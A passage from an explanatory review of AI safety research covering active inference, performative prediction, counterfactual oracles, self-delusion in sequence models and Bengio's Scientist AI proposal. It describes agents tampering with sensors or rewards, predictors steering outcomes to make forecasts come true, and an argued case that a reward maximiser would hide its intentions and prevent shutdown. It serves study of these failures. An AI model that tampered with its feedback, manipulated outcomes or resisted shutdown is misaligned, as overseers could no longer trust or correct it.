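Friston and his collaborators reply that how surprising something is depends on the agent's model. An animal's model includes being warm and fed, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising under that model. Da Costa and colleagues say more generally that the agent's model describes how things should be from its point of view, and that its behaviour makes them that way.

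Suppose an animal can stay in the room, where it will certainly go hungry, or look for food, which it finds 70% of the time. If it only wanted to predict its observations, it would stay in the room, because its uncertainty is 0 there and 0.61 outside. With a preference prior that assigns a 99% probability to being fed, staying has a risk of 4.61 and looking for food a risk of 0.78, so it goes out.

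The formula also gives the agent a reason to explore. An agent new to the dark room could learn something by looking for a light switch. But this reason fades as the agent learns the room, so it can't keep the agent out of the room permanently.

The reply works because of what the preference prior contains. Torresan and colleagues agree that minimising free energy isn't enough to give an agent goals, and that something has to specify the prior. Evolution specified it for animals. The reply also leaves open whether the animal wants to *be* fed or only to have the sensations of being fed, which a room could supply without being dark or surprising.

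### Preferring a sight or a state

A preference prior can cover observations or the hidden states of the world that cause them. Consider the diamond robot again, with a preference of 99% for success and an accurate camera. It can try to deliver the diamond, which works 80% of the time, or it can tape a photograph of a delivered diamond over the lens. Its expected free energy depends on what the prior covers:

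| Plan | Prior over what the camera shows | Prior over where the diamond is |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Tape up the photograph | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The robot with a prior over observations uses the photograph, just as the goal-seeker uses the delusion box. But the robot with a prior over states makes the delivery, as long as its model, like the models of Hibbard's agents, represents the photograph as a photograph.

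One might hope that curiosity would protect the first robot. Champion and colleagues show that for a prior over observations, risk plus ambiguity is equal to

−(information gain) − (average log-probability of the predicted observations under the prior).

The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world from its observations. Attempting the delivery has an information gain of 0.50, because the robot will see whether it worked. With the photograph over the lens, the robot learns nothing. The photograph still wins, but only because the preference is so strong. If the prior gave success 90% instead of 99%, delivery would win with a score of 0.04 against the photograph's 0.11. If delivery then worked only 60% of the time, it would score 0.31 and the photograph would win again. Information gain therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on the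 strength of the preference and the difficulty of the task. A robot would be most likely to cheat on difficult tasks that its designers cared about a lot.

A prior over observations can also specify frequencies that an untampered sensor can't produce. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor is right 60% of the time, and the prior gives one reading a probability of 80%. The matching prior over states would have to give the two states probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. Even if the diamond were always delivered, the sensor would report it only 60% of the time. Champion and colleagues treat this as a mathematical difficulty in relating two versions of expected free energy, and point out that working systems can use either version. But it also means the robot could reach 80% only by interfering with the sensor.

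Partly for this reason, they consider it mathematically safer to define preferences over states. This can be impractical when a neural network learns the states. Designers may be unable to tell which states represent success, and there may be no states to refer to until the agent has learned a model.

The ambiguity term gives a prior over states another weakness. A sensor that is right 60% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.67, while one stuck on a single reading has an ambiguity of 0 because its readings are perfectly predictable. Once the robot has delivered the diamond, it could lower its score by jamming its sensor, as long as the prior treats a jammed sensor and a working one as equally good. Novelty wouldn't prevent this if the robot had already learned how accurate the sensor was. The robot would still have a reason to keep the sensor working while it needed the readings to choose its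 actions. A designer could also give more probability to states in which the sensor works, but would have to think of that in advance.

### Preferences that learn

Designers could avoid specifying the prior by having the agent learn it. Da Costa and colleagues describe preferences that depend on the agent's data, so the agent can infer them over time. Torresan and colleagues mention a method by Noor Sajid and colleagues that uses a Dirichlet prior. In its basic form, a Dirichlet prior is a set of counts, one for each possible outcome, and each new example adds 1 to the count for its outcome.

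If the agent learns its preferences from whatever happens to it, they will drift towards common outcomes. Suppose the diamond robot starts with counts of 9 for "delivered" and 1 for "not delivered", which gives delivery a preference of 90%. It then makes 90 trips and succeeds on 30 of them. The counts are now 39 and 61, so the preference for delivery has fallen to 39%. The risk of continuing to fail two times in three has fallen to 0.01 because the preference has moved close to the robot's actual success rate, while a plan certain to deliver the diamond would have a risk of 0.94.

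This drift resembles an agent replacing its utility function with an easier one, but the agent doesn't have to choose the change. An ordinary update rule applied to the wrong data is enough to cause it. A robot that foresaw the drift would favor it if, like a hedonistic agent, it evaluated the future using the prior it would have later. Otherwise, it might avoid trips that were likely to fail, to prevent the drift.

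The source of the examples therefore matters. Jin Young Shin and colleagues proposed learning the preference prior from experts, so the prior would drift towards the outcomes experts bring about. Da Costa and colleagues want an agent to infer other agents' models of the world, which contain those agents' preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. That avoids drift towards the agent's own habits, but it makes the agent a value learner, which can misread people or influence the data it learns from.

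A compromise is to let different preferences change at different speeds. In a model with several layers, the deepest preferences, such as an animal's preferred body temperature, would stay fixed, and the ones closer to the senses would adapt. The agent could then learn to like a new food without learning to like starvation. A designer would still have to choose the right preferences for the deepest layer.

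### When ignorance looks like low risk

Torresan and colleagues kept their agents' preferences fixed, so their experiment doesn't test whether preferences drift. It shows that a fixed prior with the right goal can still favour the wrong plans.

The agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner, without knowing at first what each move did. They considered all 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reach the goal. Torresan and colleagues compared four kinds of prior. A prior was either "hard", with nearly all its probability on one square, or "soft", with its probability spread over several, and it either applied only to the final square or set a separate target for every step. They trained ten agents with each of the four kinds of prior for 200 episodes.

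With a hard prior and a target for every step, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents given only the final goal took longer, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. At some points in training, these agents scored certain failing plans better than plans that worked, mainly because the failing plans had a lower risk.

The agents had rarely tried the failing plans, so they didn't know where those plans led. A spread-out prediction is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong square is. A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the prior gives 92% to the goal and 1% to each of the other eight squares:

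| What the agent predicts for one step | Risk |
|---|---|
| Certainly at the goal | 0.08 |
| Could be on any of the nine squares | 1.91 |
| Certainly on one of the other squares | 4.61 |

A plan that spends three steps on other squares and reaches the goal on the fourth totals about 13.9. A plan whose results are completely unknown looks better because its total is lower, about 7.6.

Two things limited the damage. The agents chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than following the single best-scoring plan, and the working plans together usually had enough probability to decide the move. Trying an unfamiliar plan also showed the agent where it led, after which the plan's risk was no longer low. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an extra drive to explore.

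In a small grid, that drive is harmless and may even be useful. Where some mistakes are irreversible, it would make the agent reckless, because the agent would favor a plan for the very reason that it didn't know the consequences. This is evaluator error exploitation, because the evaluator scores uncertainty about the outcome as partial success.

### Does a bounded target help?

Risk can never fall below zero, so once an agent's predictions match its preferences, it can't improve that part of its score any further. An agent that maximises an unlimited reward, by contrast, always has a reason to continue. Some researchers suggest that goals of the first kind, modelled on hunger or body temperature, give an agent less reason to take extreme actions.

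Metoyer's experiments with artificial needs test whether a limit also protects against tampering. The agents were reinforcement learners, so the results say nothing directly about active inference, but the target was bounded in a similar way. Relief was the fall in the agent's needs, so the total for an episode was

total relief = needs at the start − needs at the end

and could never exceed the needs at the start. Yet agents with an action that reset all their needs hardly ever solved the task.

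Metoyer got the same result in a second task, where agents had to pick up a ball behind a locked door. None of 20 runs succeeded with the reset available, and all 20 succeeded without it. In one setting of the first task, a comparison with agents that had no needs at all showed that the signal itself was helpful:

| Rewards available to the agent | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
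| Task reward and relief, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and relief, with reset | 1 of 20 |

A small penalty for each reset changed the outcome. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, and with 0.1, all 20 did. These penalties are tiny compared with the reward for finishing, but the benefit of tampering was also tiny. In a simplified version of the task that left out one of the needs, the best policy gained only about 0.01 by pressing the reset.

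So a limit that worked in theory didn't help agents that learned by trial and error, and they settled for needs that were nearly always satisfied. An active inference agent that compares whole plans might avoid this failure if it could look far enough ahead to find the route to the goal. Metoyer's results don't settle whether it would, but they show that limiting what an agent can gain by tampering doesn't limit how much task performance it can lose.

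### Is active inference inherently safer?

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) argues that active inference is a better foundation for safe AI than reinforcement learning. He proposes a hierarchy of agents built on language models. Each agent would write its beliefs and preferences in ordinary language and keep them separate. Higher-level agents would pass preferences down to lower-level ones, with human values at the top. The system's starting instructions would contain safety rules that it couldn't change.

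Wen argues partly that people could read the agents' goals, which is an advantage over a table of numbers. Champion and colleagues also recommend keeping beliefs separate from preferences, though for mathematical reasons. But some program still has to judge how well a predicted outcome fits a sentence such as "keep people safe", and a search over plans can find outcomes that the program misjudges. Wen also acknowledges that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with its behaviour.

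He also argues that a drive to minimise surprise works as a natural aversion to risk, in contrast to the reward hacking of reinforcement learners. The experiment by Torresan and colleagues is evidence against this as a general rule, since their agents gave plans low risk scores because they didn't know the results. Agents that minimise expected free energy are averse to outcomes that differ from their preferences, but this aversion doesn't by itself make them careful.

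Wen also expects the drive to make agents responsive to correction, but that depends on the prior. If the prior gives high probability to doing what the user says, an agent that ignored the user would find the result surprising. If it describes only delivered diamonds, obeying an order to stop delivering them would take the agent away from its preferred states, so it has the usual reason to resist. Wen predicts that such agents will develop strategies to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and hopes that readable preferences and records of past performance will keep those strategies in check.

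He says the proposal is conceptual and its predictions are untested. He suggests measuring how agents respond to mid-task feedback and how far their preferences drift from the original rules under pressure to perform.

The harder problem for the claim is that an active inference agent acts to bring its predictions and preferences closer together, and both are inside the agent. The formula doesn't require the predictions to be about the outside world in the way the designer intended.

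Evolution is one reason animals' preferences mostly keep them in touch with reality, since animals that could satisfy their preferences by fooling themselves tended to die. People still fool themselves quite often, but many also seem to care whether their impressions are true, and would refuse a pleasant illusion if they knew it was one. In active inference, that would be a preference about hidden states, including the state of the person's own senses.

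Conflicting preferences might also keep an agent from satisfying any one of them with a trick. A student who wants to feel successful might be tempted to skip a hard exam, but take it because she also wants a friend's respect. The same could work for a robot if a trick that satisfied one preference violated another. It wouldn't work against a delusion box, which can satisfy any number of preferences about observations at once, as long as some set of observations fits them all.

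The designers of an AI system have no long record of failures like evolution's to draw on. They could test many priors and discard the ones that lead to self-deception, but only if they measured success with something the agent couldn't alter. An agent that had falsified its observations would report low expected free energy, and the report would be accurate by its own calculation.

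## Predictors whose forecasts change what they predict

Unlike an active inference agent, an ordinary predictor only issues forecasts. It can't tamper with existing training records, because its forecasts can't change past events such as last year's weather.

Many forecasts affect the events they describe. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a customer will probably default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

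A performative prediction doesn't always give the predictor an incentive. If the bank trained a model once on old loans and never updated it, the model's effects on customers would never change the model. This changes if the bank retrains the model on loans it made using the model's forecasts, or keeps whichever version predicted those loans best. The model's error can then fall either because its forecasts have improved or because they have made customers easier to predict.

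A forecast that changes its own outcome needn't involve tampering. If a forecast of default leads a customer to default, the error measure correctly records that the forecast was right. This is closer to evaluator error exploitation, because the measure gives full credit for accuracy however the predictor achieved it. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent also makes its observations more predictable, but it chooses its actions for that purpose, whereas a forecaster may have the same effect without searching for actions that produce it.

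### A bank run with three self-confirming forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, then

actual probability of a run = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9).

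A forecast is self-confirming, or a fixed point, if the actual probability equals the announced one. The fixed points here are 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper would be accurate if it announced any of the three, though the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

The training method determines which forecast the newspaper ends up with. Suppose its engineers repeatedly set the forecast to whatever probability of a run the previous forecast produced. If they start at 50%, the forecast falls to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually settles at 10%. If they start at 70%, it rises to 71.8% and settles at 90%. It stays at 60% only if it starts exactly there. This method never compares 10% with 90%, so the result depends only on the starting point.

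The engineers could instead look for the forecast with the lowest expected error, taking its effect on readers into account:

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best forecast by this standard is 100%, because it makes a bank run nearly certain, and nearly certain events are easy to predict. That forecast is still slightly too high, so a forecaster trained this way has an incentive both to cause a run and to exaggerate its probability.

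### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this difference. They define a model's performative risk as its average error on the data that result from its use. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that result from using this one, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

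One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%:

| Forecast | Announced chance of heads | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

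The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points, but it makes the coin more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle on one model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that sudden jumps in the data are common, because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, if a bank refuses every applicant whose predicted risk is above 20%, a tiny change in the model could change who gets a loan.

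According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal one, but researchers often aim for stability because it is easier to achieve. For someone worried about manipulation, stability may be the better goal in its own right, because a procedure that treats the data as fixed when it adjusts the forecast doesn't favour forecasts for their influence.

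A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that, in some problems, the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. A stable forecast can also be harmful and self-fulfilling, like the newspaper's 90% forecast of a bank run. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor produces can't show that it isn't optimal. If the newspaper announced 90% for many similar banks and nine in ten of them had runs, a check of its accuracy would find nothing wrong. To find the harm, someone would have to ask what would have happened without the forecasts.

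### Can a scoring rule remove the incentive?

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error has this property, but only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can fail when the forecast does affect the outcome, even if the effect is weak and only one forecast is self-confirming (still accurate after it is made). Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

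For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial solution. If the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as desired. But the penalty for misreporting has to vary enormously with the probability. An expert might lose millions of dollars by misreporting a probability near two-thirds, but only a few cents near one-half. The rule would also still favour one self-confirming forecast over another, so an honest forecaster could prefer a forecast that causes a bank run. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

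They therefore also consider changing how the forecaster learns. The engineers who repeatedly updated the newspaper's forecast used one such method. This method leads to honest forecasts and gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, but the forecaster may still reach a bad one by chance.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasters who advise on a decision, and proposes making them compete. Suppose plan A would succeed 10% of the time and plan B 50% of the time. A manager will choose the plan with the higher forecast, and only the chosen plan will be tested. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose B, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that B has a 5% chance, the manager chooses A, the expected error is only 0.09, and the false forecast for B is never tested.

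Now suppose two equally well-informed forecasters compete, and each one's score is its rival's error minus its own. If one lies about B and the manager chooses A, the liar gains nothing, because both made the same forecast for A. If the manager chooses B anyway, the liar scores worse than its rival. Making the outcome more predictable helps both forecasters equally, so it no longer raises either one's score.

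### Three ways for a predictor to go wrong

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published online in October 2019, is about a machine built only to predict accurately. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a forum post, summarises the problems that follow. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and prices rise. It may also push people towards whatever is easiest to predict, however unpleasant. At least three mechanisms could cause such problems.

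A predictor might consider what would happen if it announced 10% or 90%, then pick a forecast that would come true or have a low error. To do this, it must represent the forecast it is working on as its own and predict how people will react. A predictor could lack such a representation and treat the newspaper's AI as just another machine in the world. Training on old records may not produce this representation. Training on events that its own forecasts influenced might, because a version that accounted for its influence could make fewer errors.

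A predictor can also drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts even if no part of it searches for them. Suppose a man keeps asking a machine what he will have for dinner, and often takes its answer as a suggestion. The machine first learns his habits. When he follows a forecast, it comes true, and training makes the machine more likely to repeat it. His meals become more regular, and eventually the machine predicts them very well.

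The third mechanism is a component that manipulates the rest of the predictor. In the story, "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically" sometimes distorts the machine's outputs for other purposes. This makes them less accurate, but training preserves the cluster because the information it produces is useful enough overall. The other two mechanisms depend on forecasts affecting the data later used to score the predictor. This one might not, so training only on old records wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The story is an illustration and provides no evidence that such components develop.

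The forum post collects real cases of forecasts affecting events. In 2014, one forecast warned of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. The warning helped prompt the international response that kept the number far lower. The post also suggests, more speculatively, that overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 reduced turnout and contributed to her defeat. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a forum reference page, calls a prophecy self-refuting if making it reduces the chance that it will come true.

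An older paper on election polls, which the post quotes, shows that a pollster can always find at least one forecast that would come true without changing who wins. Other forecasts might also come true but change the winner. An accurate pollster could therefore decide an election, perhaps without knowing it. These cases show only that forecasts can change events, not that a predictor will learn to exploit its influence.

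### What an outer loop can find

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning programs exploit their influence on what they predict. They call a change that a program causes in its own data auto-induced distributional shift. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the program behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, even with plenty of capacity and training. An engineer might therefore see no problem until a change to the training method reveals the incentive.

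In the simplest test, a program repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The intended forecast is zero for both. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. The false forecast adds about 0.25 to the squared error. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, the squared error for that number then falls by 1 at the next step, so a program that keeps making the false forecast reduces its total error by about 0.75 per step.

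Ordinary training almost never led programs to do this, even though the incentive existed. The training method hid the incentive because it adjusts a forecast to reduce the error on the current data, without accounting for how an earlier forecast changed those data.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of programs from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. Programs in large populations often made the false forecast. A program that happened to make it had easier data and a lower error, so the outer loop copied it. The error measure had not changed, and no program had to represent its own influence on the data.

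A second experiment simulated a news service. A small neural network predicted which articles people would click on, and those predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Seeing an article increased people's interest in its subject, and people who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The data would therefore shift in any case, and the experiment tested whether the outer loop would increase the shift.

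Over 20 trials, the outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but the readers also changed faster and their interests changed more. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of reader. The outer loop caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy and more only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence.

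A possible remedy is to rotate the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that if one program makes its data easier to predict, another gets the benefit. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

The experiments date from 2020 and used very small models. They show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often this happens in large models. The mechanism doesn't depend on population-based training. Engineers who try several versions of a news service and keep the one that best predicts its readers are running an outer loop by hand. They might select the version that changes its readers most, even if they trained each version only on old data.

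### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If the problem comes from scoring forecasts on events they influenced, designers could score only forecasts that had no influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is extremely capable and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

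Occasionally and at random, their design hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. Otherwise, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its score is therefore

score = (1 if the answer stays hidden, 0 if people read it) × (accuracy of the answer).

A manipulative answer would affect people only when the score was already fixed at zero. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a counterfactual oracle. They describe it as maximising a reward, but the same rule could apply to a predictor that only learns from its errors. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms with a causal diagram that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because what happens there doesn't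 affect its score.

Suppose that without any forecast the bank has a 20% chance of a run. The counterfactual oracle would forecast 20%, even though a forecast of 100% would have a lower error if published. If the newspaper printed the 20% forecast, the actual chance would fall to 15.8%. The forecast would be slightly wrong, but the oracle would have had no incentive to cause a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true once published. The network's error fell to zero only on predictions that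 were kept hidden.

This inaccuracy may be acceptable or even useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want the warnings to prevent what they describe. A government can use a forecast of how an epidemic would develop without a warning to see what it needs to prevent. But a hospital may need to know how the epidemic will develop once people have read the forecast and reacted, which this forecast doesn't cover.

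The design also has practical limits:

- The automated system must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone actually tries the treatment while the answer is hidden.
- The oracle must not be able to manipulate the automated system, which still processes the hidden answer.
- People mustn't respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question. The original oracle might then predict a world in which they had read the other oracle's answer.
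- The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it needs about a hundred questions for each training example.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version of the oracle that hides its answer only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so people could still read every real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that are probably safe, such as the names of several companies. This restricts how the oracle can influence its readers, but a forecast that a company's shares will rise could still come true because people believe it. They therefore recommend this design for questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether people read it.

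### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A predictor can also corrupt its own beliefs without making the world easier to predict. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies sequence models, such as language models, which learn to continue a series of words, actions or observations. People can use such a model to act by having it predict an expert's next action and then taking that action.

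Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knew where the prize was, so the box the expert opened always contained it. The model must then choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 50% and picks box 1 at random.

If the model treats this choice like an entry in the expert's records, it concludes that box 1 contains the prize, because the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there. Its confidence rises from 50% to 100%, although it has learned nothing about where the prize is. If it had picked box 2, it would have become just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

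The error can also build up gradually. Suppose the expert was right only 90% of the time, and the model has to name a box several times before anyone opens one. If the model treats each of its own choices as an independent choice by the expert, its confidence in box 1 rises to 90% after naming it once, 98.8% after naming it twice, and 99.9% after naming it three times, although the actual chance is still 50%.

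Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined conversation in a fast-food restaurant. An AI says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and the customer corrects it, saying that the restaurant is serving tacos. The AI agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. On their account, a model can come to believe that cheeseburgers are on the menu because it has said so itself.

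The solution is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which means that it doesn't use them as evidence about whatever normally causes such actions. The two ways of updating give different results:

| How the model treats its choice of box 1 | Probability that box 1 contains the prize |
|---|---|
| As evidence, like the expert's choice | 100% |
| As an intervention | 50% |

The model can still learn from the *results* of its actions. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can infer that the prize is in box 2.

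To apply this rule, the model has to distinguish the parts of a sequence it produced from the rest and represent what causes what. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model to treat data either as evidence or as an intervention, depending on the error signals it gets. The problem matters less when the model's input includes everything the expert knew. If the boxes were transparent, the input would show the prize, and the model's own choice would add no information.

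Self-delusion resembles the wishful belief that can arise in planning as inference, where a program assumes success and then infers that it will be lucky. Ortega and colleagues connect the two, warning that if a model assumes it will reach a goal and then predicts its actions, it may wrongly treat the choice of goal as evidence about the world.

The model with the boxes predicts a prize every time and finds a frog half the time. It gains nothing from this delusion, which makes its predictions worse, and it doesn't choose box 1 in order to become confident. The corrupted belief comes from an ordinary update applied to the wrong kind of data, so an incentive analysis would miss the problem.

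## Scientist AI: a proposal for a system without goals or rewards

Scientist AI is a proposal for a very capable predictor that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals or receiving rewards. Its training would not take account of what its forecasts cause, and it would not treat its own outputs as evidence, since either can make a predictor go wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to building AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, the proposal's lead author, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

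### The argument against rewards

The proposal starts from an argument that a capable enough reward maximiser would tamper with its reward:

1. A reward is a number in a computer's memory, which a general-purpose agent might reach.
2. An agent that understands its own training can see that every past success put a high number in that memory location, whatever the task was.
3. If it controlled the location, it could have the maximum reward at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked.
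4. The agent acts to maximise its total reward over the long term, and goes on doing so after training.
5. People might stop it, so its best plan includes hiding its intentions and making sure nobody can switch it off.

Bengio and colleagues compare training an AI with rewards to teaching a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. Once the bear has grown, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands without doing the tricks.

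They rely on Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the formal version, so critics can again reject the fourth premise. But Bengio and colleagues also worry that a system that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Removing the reward wouldn't prevent this, so they also want to change what the system learns from text.

### Theories and answers

A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Ideally, each theory gets its weight from Bayes' rule:

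weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × (probability of the data if the theory is true)

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (weight of the theory) × (probability of the answer under it)

Together, the weights form the Bayesian posterior, which combines what the prior and the data imply about the theories. Suppose engineers ask whether a new chemical process will leak, and two theories fit the evidence. The second is three bits longer, which divides its weight by eight, but it makes the data four times as probable. The first theory then gets a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3. If the first predicts a 1% chance of a leak and the second 40%, the weighted average is about 14%, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would report 1%.

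Nobody can add up every possible theory, so neural networks have to approximate both steps. The world model can generate imaginary cases to train the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on games generated from those rules.

One of the proposal's preferred training methods, the GFlowNet, teaches a network to produce each theory with a frequency proportional to its score. If two theories score 3 and 1, the network should produce the higher-scoring one 75% of the time, whereas a maximiser would always produce it. Researchers call this score a reward, which raises the question of whether the design has only renamed the reward channel.

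The network does learn from a score that something else computes. But the score depends only on the theory and existing records, so the system's answers can't raise it unless the system can reach the training hardware. The score is stored in a computer's memory just as a reward is, so the first premise of the tampering argument still holds. The design relies on the fourth premise being false, because the system isn't supposed to choose its outputs for their effect on the score.

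### Why more computation should help

More computation makes a reward maximiser more likely to discover that it can tamper with its reward. For a Scientist AI, every departure from the posterior counts as an error, and the training objective has a single best solution. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computation to bring the system closer to the right answer.

"Right" here means implied by the data and the prior. In the chemical example, more computation would bring the network's answer closer to 14% even if the process were in fact certain to leak, and only more data could correct that error.

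The network may also never find some of the best theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, where a climber can't be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate, so that it at least doesn't overlook any that people have already proposed.

So far, researchers have used these methods to approximate posteriors over causal models only in specialised problems with short theories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown how to scale the methods to the size of leading AI systems.

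### Why hidden goals shouldn't form

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but it would have one if its training penalized mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

The Scientist AI proposal gives several reasons why the system shouldn't develop goals. Its training objective doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. Each question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra length and computation that don't help explain the data, so it gets less weight.

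These reasons apply most clearly to a perfectly trained system. A real network will make errors, and in principle the pattern of those errors could reflect a goal.

### The 2026 safety case

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address imperfect training and describe the data in more detail. The training set records direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as somebody's claim. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor learns to explain what people write without having to write like them, and it must consider a claim's truth as one possible reason someone made it.

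The short-term plan in 2025 was to fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail, a program that checks whether an AI's proposed action is too dangerous. The 2026 predictor doesn't start from a language model, because its guarantees depend on separating facts from claims.

The predictor's training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may not reward, rank or select a predictor based on the effects of its answers. Engineers therefore may not choose among saved versions by their accuracy after release, because this would create an outer loop like the one that exposed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing an answer. If several forecasts would be self-confirming, separate, auditable code chooses between them.

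Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical version of the rule, based on symmetry. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and any announced chance of a step right between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 without ever being wrong by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. It would announce 75% at both −5 and +5. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at +5 must announce 25% at −5, and therefore can't steer the marker to +10 from every position.

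It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete. A partly trained predictor will also almost certainly break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the symmetry only of the training process, and accept that this is hard to check from a system's outputs.

### What the theorem proves

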